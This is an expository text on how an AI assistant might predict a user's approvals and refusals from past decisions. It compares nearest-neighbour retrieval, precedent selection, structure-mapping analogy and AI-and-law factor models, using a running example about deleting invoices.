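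The method fails when records are sparse, even if p is smooth, because the nearest case may not be near. The problem gets worse quickly as descriptions become more detailed. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, while an assistant that asked Mara fifty questions a day would collect about 18,000 answers in a year. Graded features have the same problem. If records are spread evenly and a system uses the 1% of them in a box around the new case, that box covers 10% of each feature's range when there are two features and 63% when there are ten. With a hundred features it covers 95%, so the "neighbours" differ from the new case in almost everything.

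Embedding vectors work for many searches even though they commonly have hundreds or thousands of entries. The arithmetic above would rule this out if texts were evenly spread, but real texts cluster. A new message about a newsletter, for example, usually has close neighbours. Clustering helps predict decisions only if cases in the same cluster tend to have the same decision, and a cluster of requests to delete e-mail could easily contain both newsletters that nobody needs and invoices that the accountant needs.

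### Labels, neighbours and a prompted model

In work on permission rules, Yan measured how often tools with similar text have the same labels. A standing rule about deletion works only if the software can recognise which tools delete things. Three people independently assigned action labels to 120 tools that AI agents can call, using each tool's name, description and input format. Yan then compared the human labels with those from four automatic methods. A tool can have several labels, and "complete set" in the table means that a method found all of them and added no others.

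| Method | Complete set correct | Main action correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language model given the definitions | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keywords in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Broad read, write or admin scopes | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Labels copied from the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |

The nearest neighbour got the complete set right as often as keyword matching did, but it was far worse at identifying the main action. Keyword matching usually failed by getting only a secondary label wrong, while the neighbour's failures nearly always included the wrong main action. This is probably because tools from the same service share most of their vocabulary. A tool for reading e-mail and one for deleting it are both described in terms of messages, folders and accounts, and the verb that matters most for permission barely changes the vector.

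The comparison puts embeddings at some disadvantage. Each tool had only 119 possible neighbours, the prediction used only the closest one, and Yan chose the tools to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. The language model also had a small advantage, since Yan had refined its instructions on 20 of the 120 tools. On the other 100, it got the complete set right 69.0% of the time, still well ahead of embeddings, and the main action right 90.0% of the time.

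Even the language model made errors that would matter to a user. In a simulation where the user ruled out one category of action at a time, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Yan also ran ten difficult tools through the model ten times each, and five of them received different action labels on different runs, while the labels for ten clear tools never changed.

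Even a perfect classifier would be of limited help with Mara's invoices, because it labels a tool by what the tool can do in general, not by what a particular call would act on. Deleting newsletters and deleting invoices would use the same tool and so get the same label.

### Choosing which neighbours count

A person or a language model can read the retrieved cases and discard those that only look similar. *Case Law Grounding* tests this approach. The system embeds the new case and retrieves the 15 past cases with the highest cosine similarity. A decision-maker marks which of them apply as precedents. The system then takes the most common decision among the marked cases, using the closest one to break any tie. The precedents are binding in the sense that the decision-maker controls the outcome only by selecting them, which is much simpler than the legal meaning.

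The researchers tested the method on two tasks. In the first, 35 people who frequented three Reddit communities decided whether moderators had kept or removed comments there. In the second, 60 participants predicted the average toxicity rating, from 1 to 5, that a particular group would give social media posts. They were recruited from the two groups whose ratings were being predicted. Both groups had seen toxic content online, but only one had been targeted by it. Other participants worked from written rules instead of cases, using each community's published moderation guidelines for the first task and a list adapted from the original annotation instructions for the second. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, also did both tasks, once with cases and once with rules.

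| Group | Gain over rules, people | Gain over rules, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, raters never targeted | 16.7 points | 23.6 points |
| Toxicity, raters who had been targeted | 19.1 points | 20.8 points |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 points | 23.9 points |
| r/Games | 16.0 points | 32.9 points |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 points (not significant) | 10.6 points (not significant) |

The gains in the first four rows are large, but those for people are based on few judgements. Each participant judged ten cases, and all the human results for r/Coronavirus come from one batch of ten comments. With the planned three people per batch, 23.3 points is seven judgements out of 30. The p-values for people in these four groups range from 0.010 to 0.045. After a standard correction for five comparisons, at most one of the gains for people would remain significant, while all four gains for the language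 model would.

Participants could also learn from the precedents how the two toxicity groups differed, because the precedents came with each group's own ratings, while the list of rules was the same for both groups. That is a real advantage of cases over general rules, but it also means that a better list of rules might have narrowed the gap. The researchers drew precedents and test cases at random from the same datasets, so the results apply to new cases of familiar kinds.

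Selecting precedents seems to have helped people only when the selection was binding. The participants who marked the precedents also made their own final decisions freely after reading all 15 cases. In the four groups where binding precedents beat the rules, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made from rules. In r/AmItheAsshole, free decisions beat the rules by 20.0 points, but binding precedents did not beat them. The researchers suggest that this community's moderators tend to be lenient in ambiguous cases, which may leave less room for cases to improve on rules, but they say they have too few results to be sure. They did not test advisory precedents with the language model, because 15 cases would not fit into one prompt.

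If people do better when the software ignores their conclusions and counts the past decisions they selected, most of the accuracy may come from the past decisions. Skipping the selection and letting all 15 retrieved cases vote would test this. *Case Law Grounding* plots the accuracy of this plain vote as a reference line but reports no statistical test comparing selection with it. The large gains over written rules therefore don't show that selecting precedents improves on the nearest-neighbour method. The plain vote also takes much less computation, because selection by a language model requires a separate prompt for each of the 15 cases.

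The number of retrieved cases had no consistent effect on accuracy. The researchers simulated retrieving fewer cases by dropping selected precedents that ranked outside the top 1, 3, 5 or 10. Accuracy levelled off at about three to five cases in some groups, but in r/Games it was still improving at ten. Results were erratic with very few cases, and the researchers suspect that the right number depends on how densely past cases surround the new one. To find where accuracy levels off, a designer needs a set of cases whose correct decisions are already known.

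For Mara's invoices, the choice of relevant records would matter more than the vote. If the reader marks the newsletters, the photos and the lease as relevant, the vote is two to one for approval, but marking only the lease leads to refusal. If the reader marks none of the records as relevant, the system treats all the retrieved cases as tied and follows the closest one. The newsletters are closest in wording, so the assistant would predict approval even though its reader had found no relevant precedent.

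## Matching relations instead of labels

A reader who marks the lease as relevant to Mara's invoices has compared the relations within each case rather than the wording. Gentner's structure-mapping theory describes this kind of comparison precisely enough for a program to carry it out.

### The rules of a mapping

The theory represents each case as a set of statements about objects. An attribute describes one object, as in "the lease is old". A relation links two or more objects, as in "the partner relies on the lease". A higher-order relation links whole statements, as in "throwing out the lease causes the partner to lose proof". In programming, a term for one of these attributes or relations is called a predicate.

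A mapping pairs objects by the roles they play, which is why the lease can pair with the invoices. Each object can have only one counterpart, so the lease can't also pair with the inbox. When two relations match, their arguments (the things they link) must also match, in the same order. Pairing "the partner relies on the lease" with "the accountant relies on the invoices" therefore also pairs the partner with the accountant and the lease with the invoices.

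When several mappings satisfy these rules, the theory selects among them by systematicity, a preference for connected systems of relations over isolated ones. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, show why sharing the same relations isn't enough. If A, B and C are paired with x, y and z, a chain in which A causes B and B causes C matches one in which x causes y and y causes z. It doesn't match a case in which x causes y and z causes x, although that case also contains two causal relations. They also report an earlier experiment in which people who could draw either of two predictions from an analogy chose the one connected to the relations that the two situations shared.

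Gentner and Markman (1997) argue that people judge ordinary similarity by the same process of alignment. If so, a single procedure could compare the invoices with the lease and a forty-first newsletter with the first forty.

Other researchers treat the rules as less strict. According to Petersen and colleagues, Holyoak and Thagard proposed in 1989 that a good mapping balances one-to-one pairing, similarity of meaning and the purpose of the comparison. Purpose matters because someone comparing the lease and the invoices in Mara's records to plan storage space would care about paper and file sizes, and could ignore the accountant.

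### Running the engine on the invoices

The structure-mapping engine is a program that Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner published in 1989 to implement the theory. It takes two cases written as predicates and looks for the best mapping between them. The table gives one way to write Mara's lease and invoices.

| Fact | Lease (record C) | Invoices (new case) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | destroys(throwing out, lease) | destroys(deleting, invoices) |
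| 2 | only-copy-of(lease, rental terms) | only-copy-of(invoices, sales) |
| 3 | relies-on(partner, lease) | relies-on(accountant, invoices) |
| 4 | loses-proof-of(partner, rental terms) | loses-proof-of(accountant, sales) |
| 5 | Facts 1, 2 and 3 together cause fact 4 | Facts 1, 2 and 3 together cause fact 4 |
| 6 | refuses(Mara, throwing out) | Not known |
| 7 | Fact 4 is the reason for fact 6 | Not known |
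| 8 | None | relies-on(Mara, accountant) |

The engine first finds local matches by pairing each relation in one case with every relation of the same name in the other, then pairing their arguments. "Throwing out" pairs with "deleting" because both are the first argument of "destroys". At this stage, matches can contradict each other. The partner's reliance on the lease matches the accountant's reliance on the invoices, but it also matches Mara's reliance on the accountant, which would pair the lease with a person.

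Next, the engine merges local matches into the largest combinations that break no rule. Facts 1 to 5 fit together because they always pair the lease with the invoices and the partner with the accountant. The match with fact 8 contradicts both pairings, so it forms a separate mapping.

The engine then scores each mapping. Under its original default weights, a match between two relations gets 0.5 if they have the same name, 0.3 if they are at the same level (both link objects, for example, or both link statements) and 0.4 if their arguments could match. These combine to give 1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.3)(1 − 0.4) = 0.79. Each match also passes 80% of its score down to the arguments it links. The causal relation in fact 5 therefore passes 0.632 to each of the four facts it connects, raising each from 0.79 to 1 − (0.21)(0.368) = 0.92. This is how the engine favours systematicity. Object matches receive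 evidence in the same way from every relation the objects appear in. Adding all the matches gives 8.06 for the main mapping and 2.05 for the stray one.

The newsletters are a much worse match for the invoices, with a score of 3.71. They share two relations with the invoices (the action destroys both, and both are in the inbox), but no causal relation connects those two relations. Both sets of e-mails are also old, but the engine ignores shared attributes unless a matching higher-order relation includes them.

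The last step produces candidate inferences, which are statements from the precedent that have no counterpart in the new case but are connected to the part that matched. In the lease case, the partner's loss of proof is the reason for a refusal. The engine copies this reason to the new case and substitutes the paired objects, so the accountant's loss of proof becomes a reason to refuse the deletion. It puts a placeholder in place of Mara's name because she appears only in the unmatched facts about the lease. The assistant is predicting Mara's decision, so it fills in her name and predicts that she will refuse.

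A candidate inference can be false. Suppose record A included Mara's reason for approving the deletion, which was that nobody relied on the newsletters. Copying her approval to the invoices would also copy the claim that nobody relies on the invoices, which fact 3 contradicts.

The mapping also changes when the facts change. If the accountant has closed the books and no longer needs the invoices, facts 3, 4 and 5 disappear from the new case. The lease's score drops to 3.71, the same as the newsletters' score, so the scores no longer give a reason to prefer the refusal. The lease's score would also drop if the assistant had merely failed to record the accountant's role. In that case, the engine would suggest that somebody relies on the invoices, with a placeholder for that person, and the assistant could check before deleting anything.

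### What people recall and what they judge sound

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) tested whether people can use an analogy from a distant subject. Participants had to help a doctor destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Strong rays would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, weak rays would leave the tumour unharmed, and the doctor couldn't operate. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once. Some participants first read about a general attacking a fortress. A large force would set off mines on the roads, so he sent small groups down different roads to meet at the fortress.

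In the first experiment, the researchers told participants to use the story as a hint, let them reread it and prompted those who got stuck. All ten people who read about the converging army proposed converging rays, compared with none of the ten who read no story. People could also transfer a bad solution. In another version, the general dug a tunnel under the mines. Although the problem ruled out operating, eight of the ten people who read this version suggested operating or inserting a tube through the stomach wall, compared with 43% of the other participants.

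In Gentner and colleagues' summary of this research, about 10% of people found the converging solution unaided, 30% found it after reading the army story, and 75% found it when told that the story might be relevant. Most people who could have used the analogy therefore didn't think of it without a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and found that, without a hint, people who had read the story did no better than people who hadn't.

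Distance between fields seems to be part of the difficulty. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that novices in statistics and programming often use worked examples as guides, but that people transfer solutions without prompting much less often when the problems come from different fields and look different.

The 1993 experiments by Gentner and colleagues tested how people recall a case separately from how they judge it. In the first, 30 students read 32 short stories. About a week later, they read 18 new ones and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. Each new story resembled one of the originals, but the type of resemblance varied. In one original, a hunter's arrows missed a hawk, she gave him feathers, and he promised never to shoot at hawks again. In the surface match, an eagle gave a sportsman feathers to secure a similar promise, but he later shot her. In the analogy, a country's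 missiles missed its neighbour, the neighbour offered to sell it computers, and the country promised never to attack again. A third version shared only individual events with the original.

The students then rated how soundly they could draw conclusions about one story from the other, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| New story shares with the original | Original recalled | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, objects and events | 78% | 2.80 |
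| Events and causal structure | 44% | 4.40 |
| Events only | 25% | 2.74 |

Shared characters and objects made people much more likely to recall a story but hardly affected how sound they rated the match. Shared causal structure raised both recall and soundness ratings, though it helped recall less than surface likeness did. The researchers' instructions warned students against superficial resemblance, which might have influenced the ratings. In the second experiment, they removed this warning and used separate groups of raters, and they report the same overall pattern across their studies. In a fourth experiment, people could still pick out the relational match when asked to choose between possible originals, which suggests they had stored the structure but failed to retrieve it.

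Researchers disagree about how strongly surface similarity affects recall. Holyoak and Koh varied the story that people read before the tumour problem and found that surface and structural similarity affected spontaneous recall about equally. Gentner and colleagues reply that people solving a problem may discard useless memories before mentioning them, so such studies measure both recall and judgement.

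Later work suggests that the order of events matters too. In the classic experiments, people read a solved case before seeing the problem. Christensen and Schunn (2005) studied people who saw a relevant cue after failing to solve a problem. Even those who hadn't been told of the connection used it more often than their usual behaviour after distracting tasks would predict. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving inert knowledge*, accept that some spontaneous relational transfer occurs but maintain that people are mostly reminded of past situations by surface features. The 2005 result is compatible with this because it concerns people who already have an unsolved problem in mind.

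Mara's assistant could use both findings. It can search directly for relational matches instead of waiting for a similar-looking case. If it has set the invoice request aside as an open question, it can also compare each new judgement with that request.

### Retrieval in two stages

Comparing the structure of a new case with every record is slow when there are thousands of records. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) describe MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen"), a program that models human retrieval in two stages.

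The first stage reduces each case to a content vector, which lists how often each predicate occurs in the case. The program multiplies the corresponding counts for the new case and a stored case, then adds the results. This is quick but ignores how the parts fit together, so "Mara relies on the accountant" and "the accountant relies on Mara" produce the same vector. In the version that Blass and Forbus used for court cases, up to three cases with high totals go on to the second stage, where the structure-mapping engine compares them in full with the new case.

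This division fits the experimental results. The first stage can pass a case that contains similar things in a different arrangement, and the second stage can then reject it. People seem to do something similar. In a study by Novick that Gentner and colleagues cite, both novice and expert mathematicians often first recalled problems that only looked similar, but the experts rejected them faster.

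The second stage can't recover a case that the first stage missed. With the predicates in the table above, the lease has a higher total than the newsletters, so it reaches the second stage. But if the first stage counted ordinary words, newsletter deletions could fill all three places. A designer could reduce this risk by merging near-identical records before the search or by reserving a place for a refusal.

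### From stories to judgements

Forbus's research group applied structure mapping to moral judgement in MoralDM, a program published in 2008. It decided dilemmas from psychology experiments by using both general principles and analogies to dilemmas it had already solved. In 2023, Blass and Forbus turned to decided court cases in *Analogical Reasoning, Generalization, and Rule Learning for Common Law Reasoning*.

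The researchers used 100 historical Illinois cases about assault, battery and trespass. Courts had found someone liable in 71 of them. The researchers gave the software the facts of each case and the kind of wrong at issue, and it had to produce the court's conclusion, including who had done what to whom. They tested it on each case using what it had learned from the others, including later cases that the original court could not have used.

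All three methods began by merging similar cases into generalisations. When two cases matched well enough for the program to infer one's conclusion from the other, it merged them and recorded how often each fact occurred. It then dropped facts that appeared in fewer than 60% of the merged cases.

One method then reasoned by direct analogy, using MAC/FAC to search both merged and unmerged cases and returning the first complete conclusion that a mapping produced. The other two used only merged cases in which courts had found someone liable. One drew an analogy to a merged case and checked whether the new case lacked any of the merged case's facts, while the other turned the merged cases into logical rules.

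Mara's two refusals show how merging works. Suppose the descriptions of the lease and the salary sheet both include the fact that someone else would be harmed. Merging keeps that fact because it occurs in both cases. It drops the fact about the only copy, which occurs in one of the two cases and so falls below the 60% cutoff. The resulting rule is that Mara refuses when an action would harm someone else, which also covers the invoices.

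The table shows how many court cases each method got right with its first answer.

| Method | All 100 cases | Someone liable (71) | Nobody liable (29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from merged cases | 47 | 23 | 24 |
| Analogy to merged cases only, strictest version | 28 | 2 | 26 |
| Direct analogy | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| legalBERT, a language model trained on legal text | 33 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-J, an older text-generating model | 12 | 11 | 1 |

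The learned rules did best, but the program answered that nobody was liable whenever no rule applied, and that default alone would have got 29 cases right. The rules correctly found liability in 23 more cases but got five of those 29 wrong, a net gain of 18.

The other totals aren't directly comparable. LegalBERT chose from four possible answers, so it would have got about 25 right by guessing. The analogical methods had to construct an answer that named the right people and action. A program that only had to say "liable" or "not liable" could get 71 right by always saying "liable". The results therefore don't show how well structure mapping would predict a plain yes or no from Mara.

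Blass and Forbus also let some methods check their answers against the court's decision and try again, up to six times. Direct analogy rose from 17 correct cases to 46. They conclude that the software often retrieves a useful case but doesn't put it first, and that better retrieval would help. But the extra attempts themselves may explain some of the gain, because GPT-J, which had no case retrieval, rose from 12 to 52 under the same procedure. An assistant facing a new request can't check its answer this way before acting.

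Individual precedents stayed useful even after the program had merged similar ones. Direct analogy solved 17 cases on its first attempt, 11 of them by comparison with a single unmerged case. A system that learns general rules from Mara's decisions should probably keep the original records as well.

### Who writes the predicates

In 1992, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter objected that the structure-mapping engine relies on people to decide which facts belong in a case and how to describe them. In their view, most of the intelligence lies in that decision. Once two situations are described with the same few relations, matching them is relatively easy.

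This objection applies to the invoice example, whose encoding uses "destroys" for both throwing out a lease and deleting e-mails. If the encoding used "discards" in one case and "deletes" in the other, the engine would not pair the two actions. The encoding also states that Mara refused because her partner would lose proof, but her record contains no reason. Someone supplied that reason by adding fact 7, which lets the engine predict a refusal from the matching structure.

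Even accurate additions can change which precedent scores highest. If the encoder also recorded who sent the newsletters and the invoices, when they arrived, and which account received them, these three shared relations would raise the newsletters' score from 3.71 to 8.10, just above the lease's 8.06. None of them has anything to do with why Mara might refuse, so the preference for connected relations gives only limited protection against a long list of irrelevant ones.

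Describing cases in too much or too little detail can also make them harder to match. Gick and Holyoak's army story and tumour problem don't match perfectly, because the mines would destroy the army, while the rays would destroy the tissue around the tumour. The mismatch disappears if both cases are described more generally, as ones where a direct attack is impossible. Gick and Holyoak suggest that the best level of description is the one at which the two cases correspond most, but they warn that a very abstract description omits important parts of the match. An encoder who sees only one of the cases can't know that level in advance.

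One reply is to automate the encoding. In *Extracting and Applying Legal Rules from Precedent Cases*, Blass (2023) reports that a language-processing program extracted the predicates for the court cases from text, and that nobody wrote any by hand or added specialised legal concepts. This answers part of the objection, but the program worked from simplified English descriptions instead of the courts' own wording, so the simplification could still determine which facts reached the engine.

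Language models can read ordinary text, so they might remove that step. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on stories. Its system, YARN, uses a language model to split each story into events and replace each event with a more general label. For example, "Johnny had too many projects" becomes "tasks workload". The model can also label an event's role and whether it is good or bad for the main character. YARN then compares the labels from two stories by vector similarity and builds a one-to-one mapping between the stories.

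The task was to pick the story analogous to a given one. One test had 360 four-option questions about very short stories, and the other had 1,096 two-option questions about longer stories. The researchers divided the longer stories into near analogies, where the right answer also looked similar to the original, and far analogies, where it didn't. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open language model.

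| Method | Short stories | Longer, near | Longer, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Mapping the original event phrases | 17% | 67% | 24% |
| Mapping general labels | 41% | 67% | 46% |
| Mapping general labels with role and good or bad | 46% | 63% | 47% |
| Language model choosing directly | 37% | 52% | 52% |
| Language model reasoning before it chooses | 41% | 79% | 42% |

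Generated labels clearly helped. Without them, the mapping followed surface likeness so closely that it did worse than chance on short stories and far analogies. A second small model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the same pattern. Even with labels, the mapping was slightly below chance on far analogies.

The far analogies include a group much like Mara's problem, in which the right story looks different from the original and the wrong one looks similar. Even with the best event labels, accuracy on this group was only 41% with Qwen and 42% with Llama, below the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen did better than chance when it reduced each whole story to a single general label. But a story with one label has no internal structure left to map, so the program only compares two phrases. If a language model described both the lease and the invoices as "destroying someone's only proof", almost any comparison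 would match them, and the match would come almost entirely from the encoder, as the objection says.

The researchers traced some failures to the encoding. The models sometimes kept surface details, missed an event's purpose or confused causes with results. In one example, the model attributed a neighbour's graduation to a worker. A similar mistake in Mara's case could leave the accountant out of the description.

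Other failures came from YARN's matching, which compares labels by vector similarity and can rate "reward for hard work" and "rejection after hard work" as close. When Khojasteh and colleagues tried a preliminary score based on whether statements support or contradict each other, accuracy on the hardest group rose to 60%. The tests also have faults. Shared grammar can reveal the answer to some short questions, and some of the longer analogies share only a moral and describe opposite events. We therefore can't tell from these results how a stronger model would perform with a full structure-mapping engine, which also matches causal relations.

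The best level of generality also varied with the type of story. Near analogies did better when the labels kept some specific detail, while the hardest far analogies did better with more general labels. Mara's assistant has to choose a level before it knows which kind of request it has. "Deletes old e-mail" describes another newsletter request well but leaves out what matters about the invoices. "Destroys a record someone needs" includes it, but the assistant can only write that description if it has already asked who needs the invoices. It could write both descriptions, search with each, and look more closely when the two searches return precedents that support different decisions.

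## Precedent as a constraint: factors, stronger cases and distinctions

The methods so far treat a past judgement as evidence that closer or more numerous judgements can outweigh. Fifty approved newsletter deletions could outweigh Mara's one refusal to throw out the lease. In common-law courts, by contrast, a single past decision can settle a new case, whatever courts decided in cases that differ from it in relevant ways. *Case Law Grounding* calls its selected precedents binding but still counts them as votes. Researchers in AI and law, a field that builds computer models of legal reasoning, have defined more exactly when one past case settles a new one.

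### HYPO and CATO

Much of this research uses American trade secret law, in which a company (the plaintiff) claims that another party (the defendant) misused its confidential information. HYPO, a program that Kevin Ashley described in 1991, represented cases along dimensions. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2022) explains that a dimension is usually a range of values that increasingly favour one side. For example, the more outsiders the plaintiff had told about the secret, the better for the defendant. HYPO's user had to decide which side a given value favoured.

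CATO, which Vincent Aleven presented in 1997 as a way to teach legal argument, uses factors instead. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that always favours the same side. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) lists CATO's 26 factors, 13 for each side. For example, the plaintiff's case is stronger if the defendant bribed an employee, and weaker if anyone could work out the secret by taking the product apart. The absence of a factor usually favours neither side.

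CATO constructs an argument in three steps. First, one side cites the precedent decided in its favour that shares the most factors with the new case. The other side then cites a counterexample that is at least as close to the new case, or distinguishes the precedent. A difference counts as a distinction only if it weakens the first side's position, either because the precedent had a helpful factor that the new case lacks or because the new case has a harmful factor that the precedent lacked. Finally, the first side tries to answer these objections.

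A party can answer a distinction by downplaying it. In an example that Bench-Capon discusses, the defendant in the precedent obtained the secret by deception, while the defendant in the new case bribed an employee. The defendant can point out that there was no deception this time. The plaintiff can reply that bribery is also an improper way to get a secret, so it can take deception's place in the argument. CATO finds such replies with a hierarchy that groups factors under broader concerns.

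CATO lays out the arguments, but its user has to judge which side has the better ones. The philosopher John Horty proposed two models to answer a narrower question, which is when a court can decide only one way without contradicting its earlier decisions.

### The result model

Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, set out both models formally. In the result model, a precedent forces the same decision in a new case if

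1. the new case has every factor that supported the decision in the precedent, and
2. the new case has no opposing factor that the precedent lacked.

Let P⁺ be the set of the precedent's factors in favour of its decision and P⁻ the set of those against, and let N⁺ and N⁻ be the new case's factors for and against the same decision. The two conditions are P⁺ ⊆ N⁺ and N⁻ ⊆ P⁻. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori* because the new case is at least as strong as one that already succeeded.

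Four factors are enough to describe Mara's decisions about getting rid of things.

| Case | Factors for deletion | Factors against deletion | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: newsletters | Frees space, old | None | Approved |
| B: duplicate photos | Frees space | None | Approved |
| C: signed lease | Frees space, old | Only copy, someone relies on it | Refused |
| New case: invoices | Frees space, old | Only copy, someone relies on it | None yet |

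The decision on the lease forces refusal of the invoice deletion, because the invoices have both of the lease's factors against deletion and no factor in favour that the lease lacked. The decision on the newsletters doesn't force approval. The invoices have both of the factors that supported deleting the newsletters, but they also have two opposing factors that the newsletters lacked.

This result depends on how the assistant described the lease. The table is based on the assumption that throwing it out would free some space in a drawer. If the assistant had recorded only "old" as a reason to throw it out, "frees space" would be an extra reason to delete the invoices, and the decision about the lease would no longer force a refusal.

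Repeating an approval adds nothing in this model. Approving another fifty newsletter deletions would not change how the lease affects the invoices. Even the first batch of newsletters adds nothing, because the photos already require approval of any deletion that frees space and has no factor against it. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) calls a case a "landmark" if it sets a new precedent relative to the others. Mara's landmarks are the photos and the lease.

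The model also works with quantities. In one of van Woerkom and colleagues' examples, someone has judged a 30-year-old with five previous offences to be at high risk of reoffending. If youth and previous offences both raise the risk, the same judgement must apply to a 24-year-old with ten. A weighted average can't extend a trend in Mara's approvals to prices beyond those on record, but in the result model, one refusal of a $100 purchase forces a refusal at $500 if only the price differs.

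### The reason model

A decision alone doesn't show which supporting factors mattered, so the result model requires all of them to be present again. The reason model also uses the decision-maker's explanation. In this model, a precedent consists of the facts s, the decision x, and a stated reason X, which contains some or all of the factors in s that favour x.

The decision ranks X above the opposing factors in that case. Any set of factors that contains X also outranks any set made up only of those opposing factors. A record is inconsistent if it ranks a set Y above a set Z and also Z above Y. A court may add a new decision, with its reason, only if the record stays consistent. If the stated reason always includes every supporting factor, this model gives the same results as the result model.

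An Alabama court's 1987 decision about the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade shows how the reason and result models differ. In Bench-Capon's analysis, the recipe's owner had taken security measures and the drink was unique, but others could easily duplicate it. The court didn't mention uniqueness when it discussed how easily the drink could be copied. Under the reason model, the decision can therefore count as ranking security measures above ease of copying, even for products that aren't unique. Under the result model, a later defendant could distinguish the case by pointing out that the new product isn't unique.

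Suppose Mara said she was keeping the lease because her partner relied on it. The table compares what each model then implies for several requests.

| Request | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the invoices | Refuse | Refuse |
| Delete them when copies are on the shared drive | Open | Refuse |
| Delete them when the accountant no longer needs them | Open | Open |
| Delete another batch of newsletters | Approve | Approve |

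The second row shows both the benefit and the risk of recording reasons. By Mara's explanation, someone's reliance outweighs age and freeing space, whether or not other copies exist. If she left out the missing copies only because she was answering quickly, the assistant will refuse a deletion she would have accepted. The same risk applies if she picks her reason from a menu.

A stated reason works much like a rule that later cases can qualify. Philosophers disagree about whether every analogy depends on an unstated rule of this kind.

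### Distinguishing the lease

Now suppose the invoices are more than seven years old, and a rule requires Mara to delete customer records of that age. This adds a third factor in favour of deletion, which was absent from the lease case. The second condition of the result model therefore fails, and the lease case no longer requires a refusal.

In the reason model, Mara may now approve the deletion, but her reason has to include the seven-year rule. If her only reason were that deleting the invoices would free space, she would be ranking space above reliance, and she ranked reliance above space when she decided about the lease. She did not compare a legal duty with reliance in that decision.

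Her approval would then constrain later decisions. If she cites the seven-year rule alone, she ranks it above both "only copy" and "someone relies on it". The next time the rule covers a client's file, she would have to approve even if the client relies on the only copy. To refuse, she would need a new opposing factor, such as a tax inspector's order to keep the file.

Distinguishing a precedent stops it from binding the new case but doesn't show that the opposite decision is right. The formal models don't measure how important a difference is. If the assistant's list included "has a messy file name" as a factor in favour of deletion, a messy name would distinguish the invoices from the lease just as the seven-year rule does. CATO handles this better because it checks whether another factor can cancel or replace the distinguishing factor. The inspector's order could plausibly cancel the seven-year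 rule, because both concern Mara's legal duties.

### Silent and contradictory records

The four factors in Mara's table can occur in 16 combinations. Under the result model, her three disposal decisions settle six of them, forcing approval in two and refusal in four. If she gives the partner's reliance as her reason for keeping the lease, they settle ten under the reason model. A longer list of factors describes cases more fully but leaves more of them unsettled. Adding the seven-year rule as a fifth factor doubles the number of combinations to 32, but the same decisions settle only eight under the result model.

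Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that a record can never be complete if it describes people by age and number of previous offences, with no upper limit on either. There could always be someone older than anyone judged high-risk who also has more offences than anyone judged low-risk. The record can't settle that person's case, because their age suggests low risk while their offences suggest high risk.

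When precedents don't settle how factors rank, judges have to choose a ranking. Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe some of the arguments they can use: one value matters more than another, a decision would cause a large number of lawsuits, or only the legislature should make such a change. The judge's choice then becomes a precedent. An assistant that guesses Mara's decision has no comparable authority, so it shouldn't add its guess to her record. Otherwise its later predictions would be based partly on judgements she never made.

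A record can also be inconsistent. Suppose Mara once hurriedly approved deleting some old contracts. Deleting them freed space, but they were the only copies and a client relied on them, the same four factors as in the lease case. She would then have to approve the invoice deletion to be consistent with her decision on the contracts, and refuse it to be consistent with her decision on the lease.

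Legal systems have ways to resolve such conflicts. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) formalises a common-law principle under which the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. In its example, six earlier decisions bear on a new case but disagree. Two come from courts that can't bind the deciding court, and the court that made the third later overruled it, so only the other three can still be binding. Horty has also sketched a version of the reason model for records that already contain conflicts.

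Mara's assistant has no hierarchy of courts to consult, but it could rank a decision she made after reading a full description above a hurried click. Always preferring her latest decision would be riskier, because later answers can reflect fatigue as well as a change of mind.

Bench-Capon notes that courts may not decide as these models require in practice, and some courts have the authority to depart from precedent. In Di Florio and colleagues' account of England and Wales, the Supreme Court isn't formally bound by its own decisions, while the Court of Appeal is. A forced decision is the one a person would have to make to stay consistent with her precedents, so it predicts her actual decision only as well as she follows them. The kidney studies showed that people sometimes decide even identical cases differently.

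### How often data satisfy the constraint

Van Woerkom and colleagues tested the result model on several datasets by treating each row as a decided case. They counted a case as consistent if no other case forced the opposite outcome. To decide which outcome each feature favours, they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature affects the probability of an outcome.

| Dataset | Cases | Landmarks | Consistent |
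|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, poisonous or not | 8,124 | 23 | 100% |
| Reoffending risk, labelled by a fixed rule | 907 | 6 | 100% |
| Duty to repair damage under Dutch law, labelled by a formula | 1,024 | 18 | 98.6% |
| Customers leaving a fictional phone company | 7,010 | 6,009 | 95.6% |
| University admission | 500 | 90 | 91.2% |
| Fictional welfare benefit, labelled by a formula | 99,988 | 462 | 48.5% |
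| Actual reoffending within two years | 5,873 | 88 | 8.1% |

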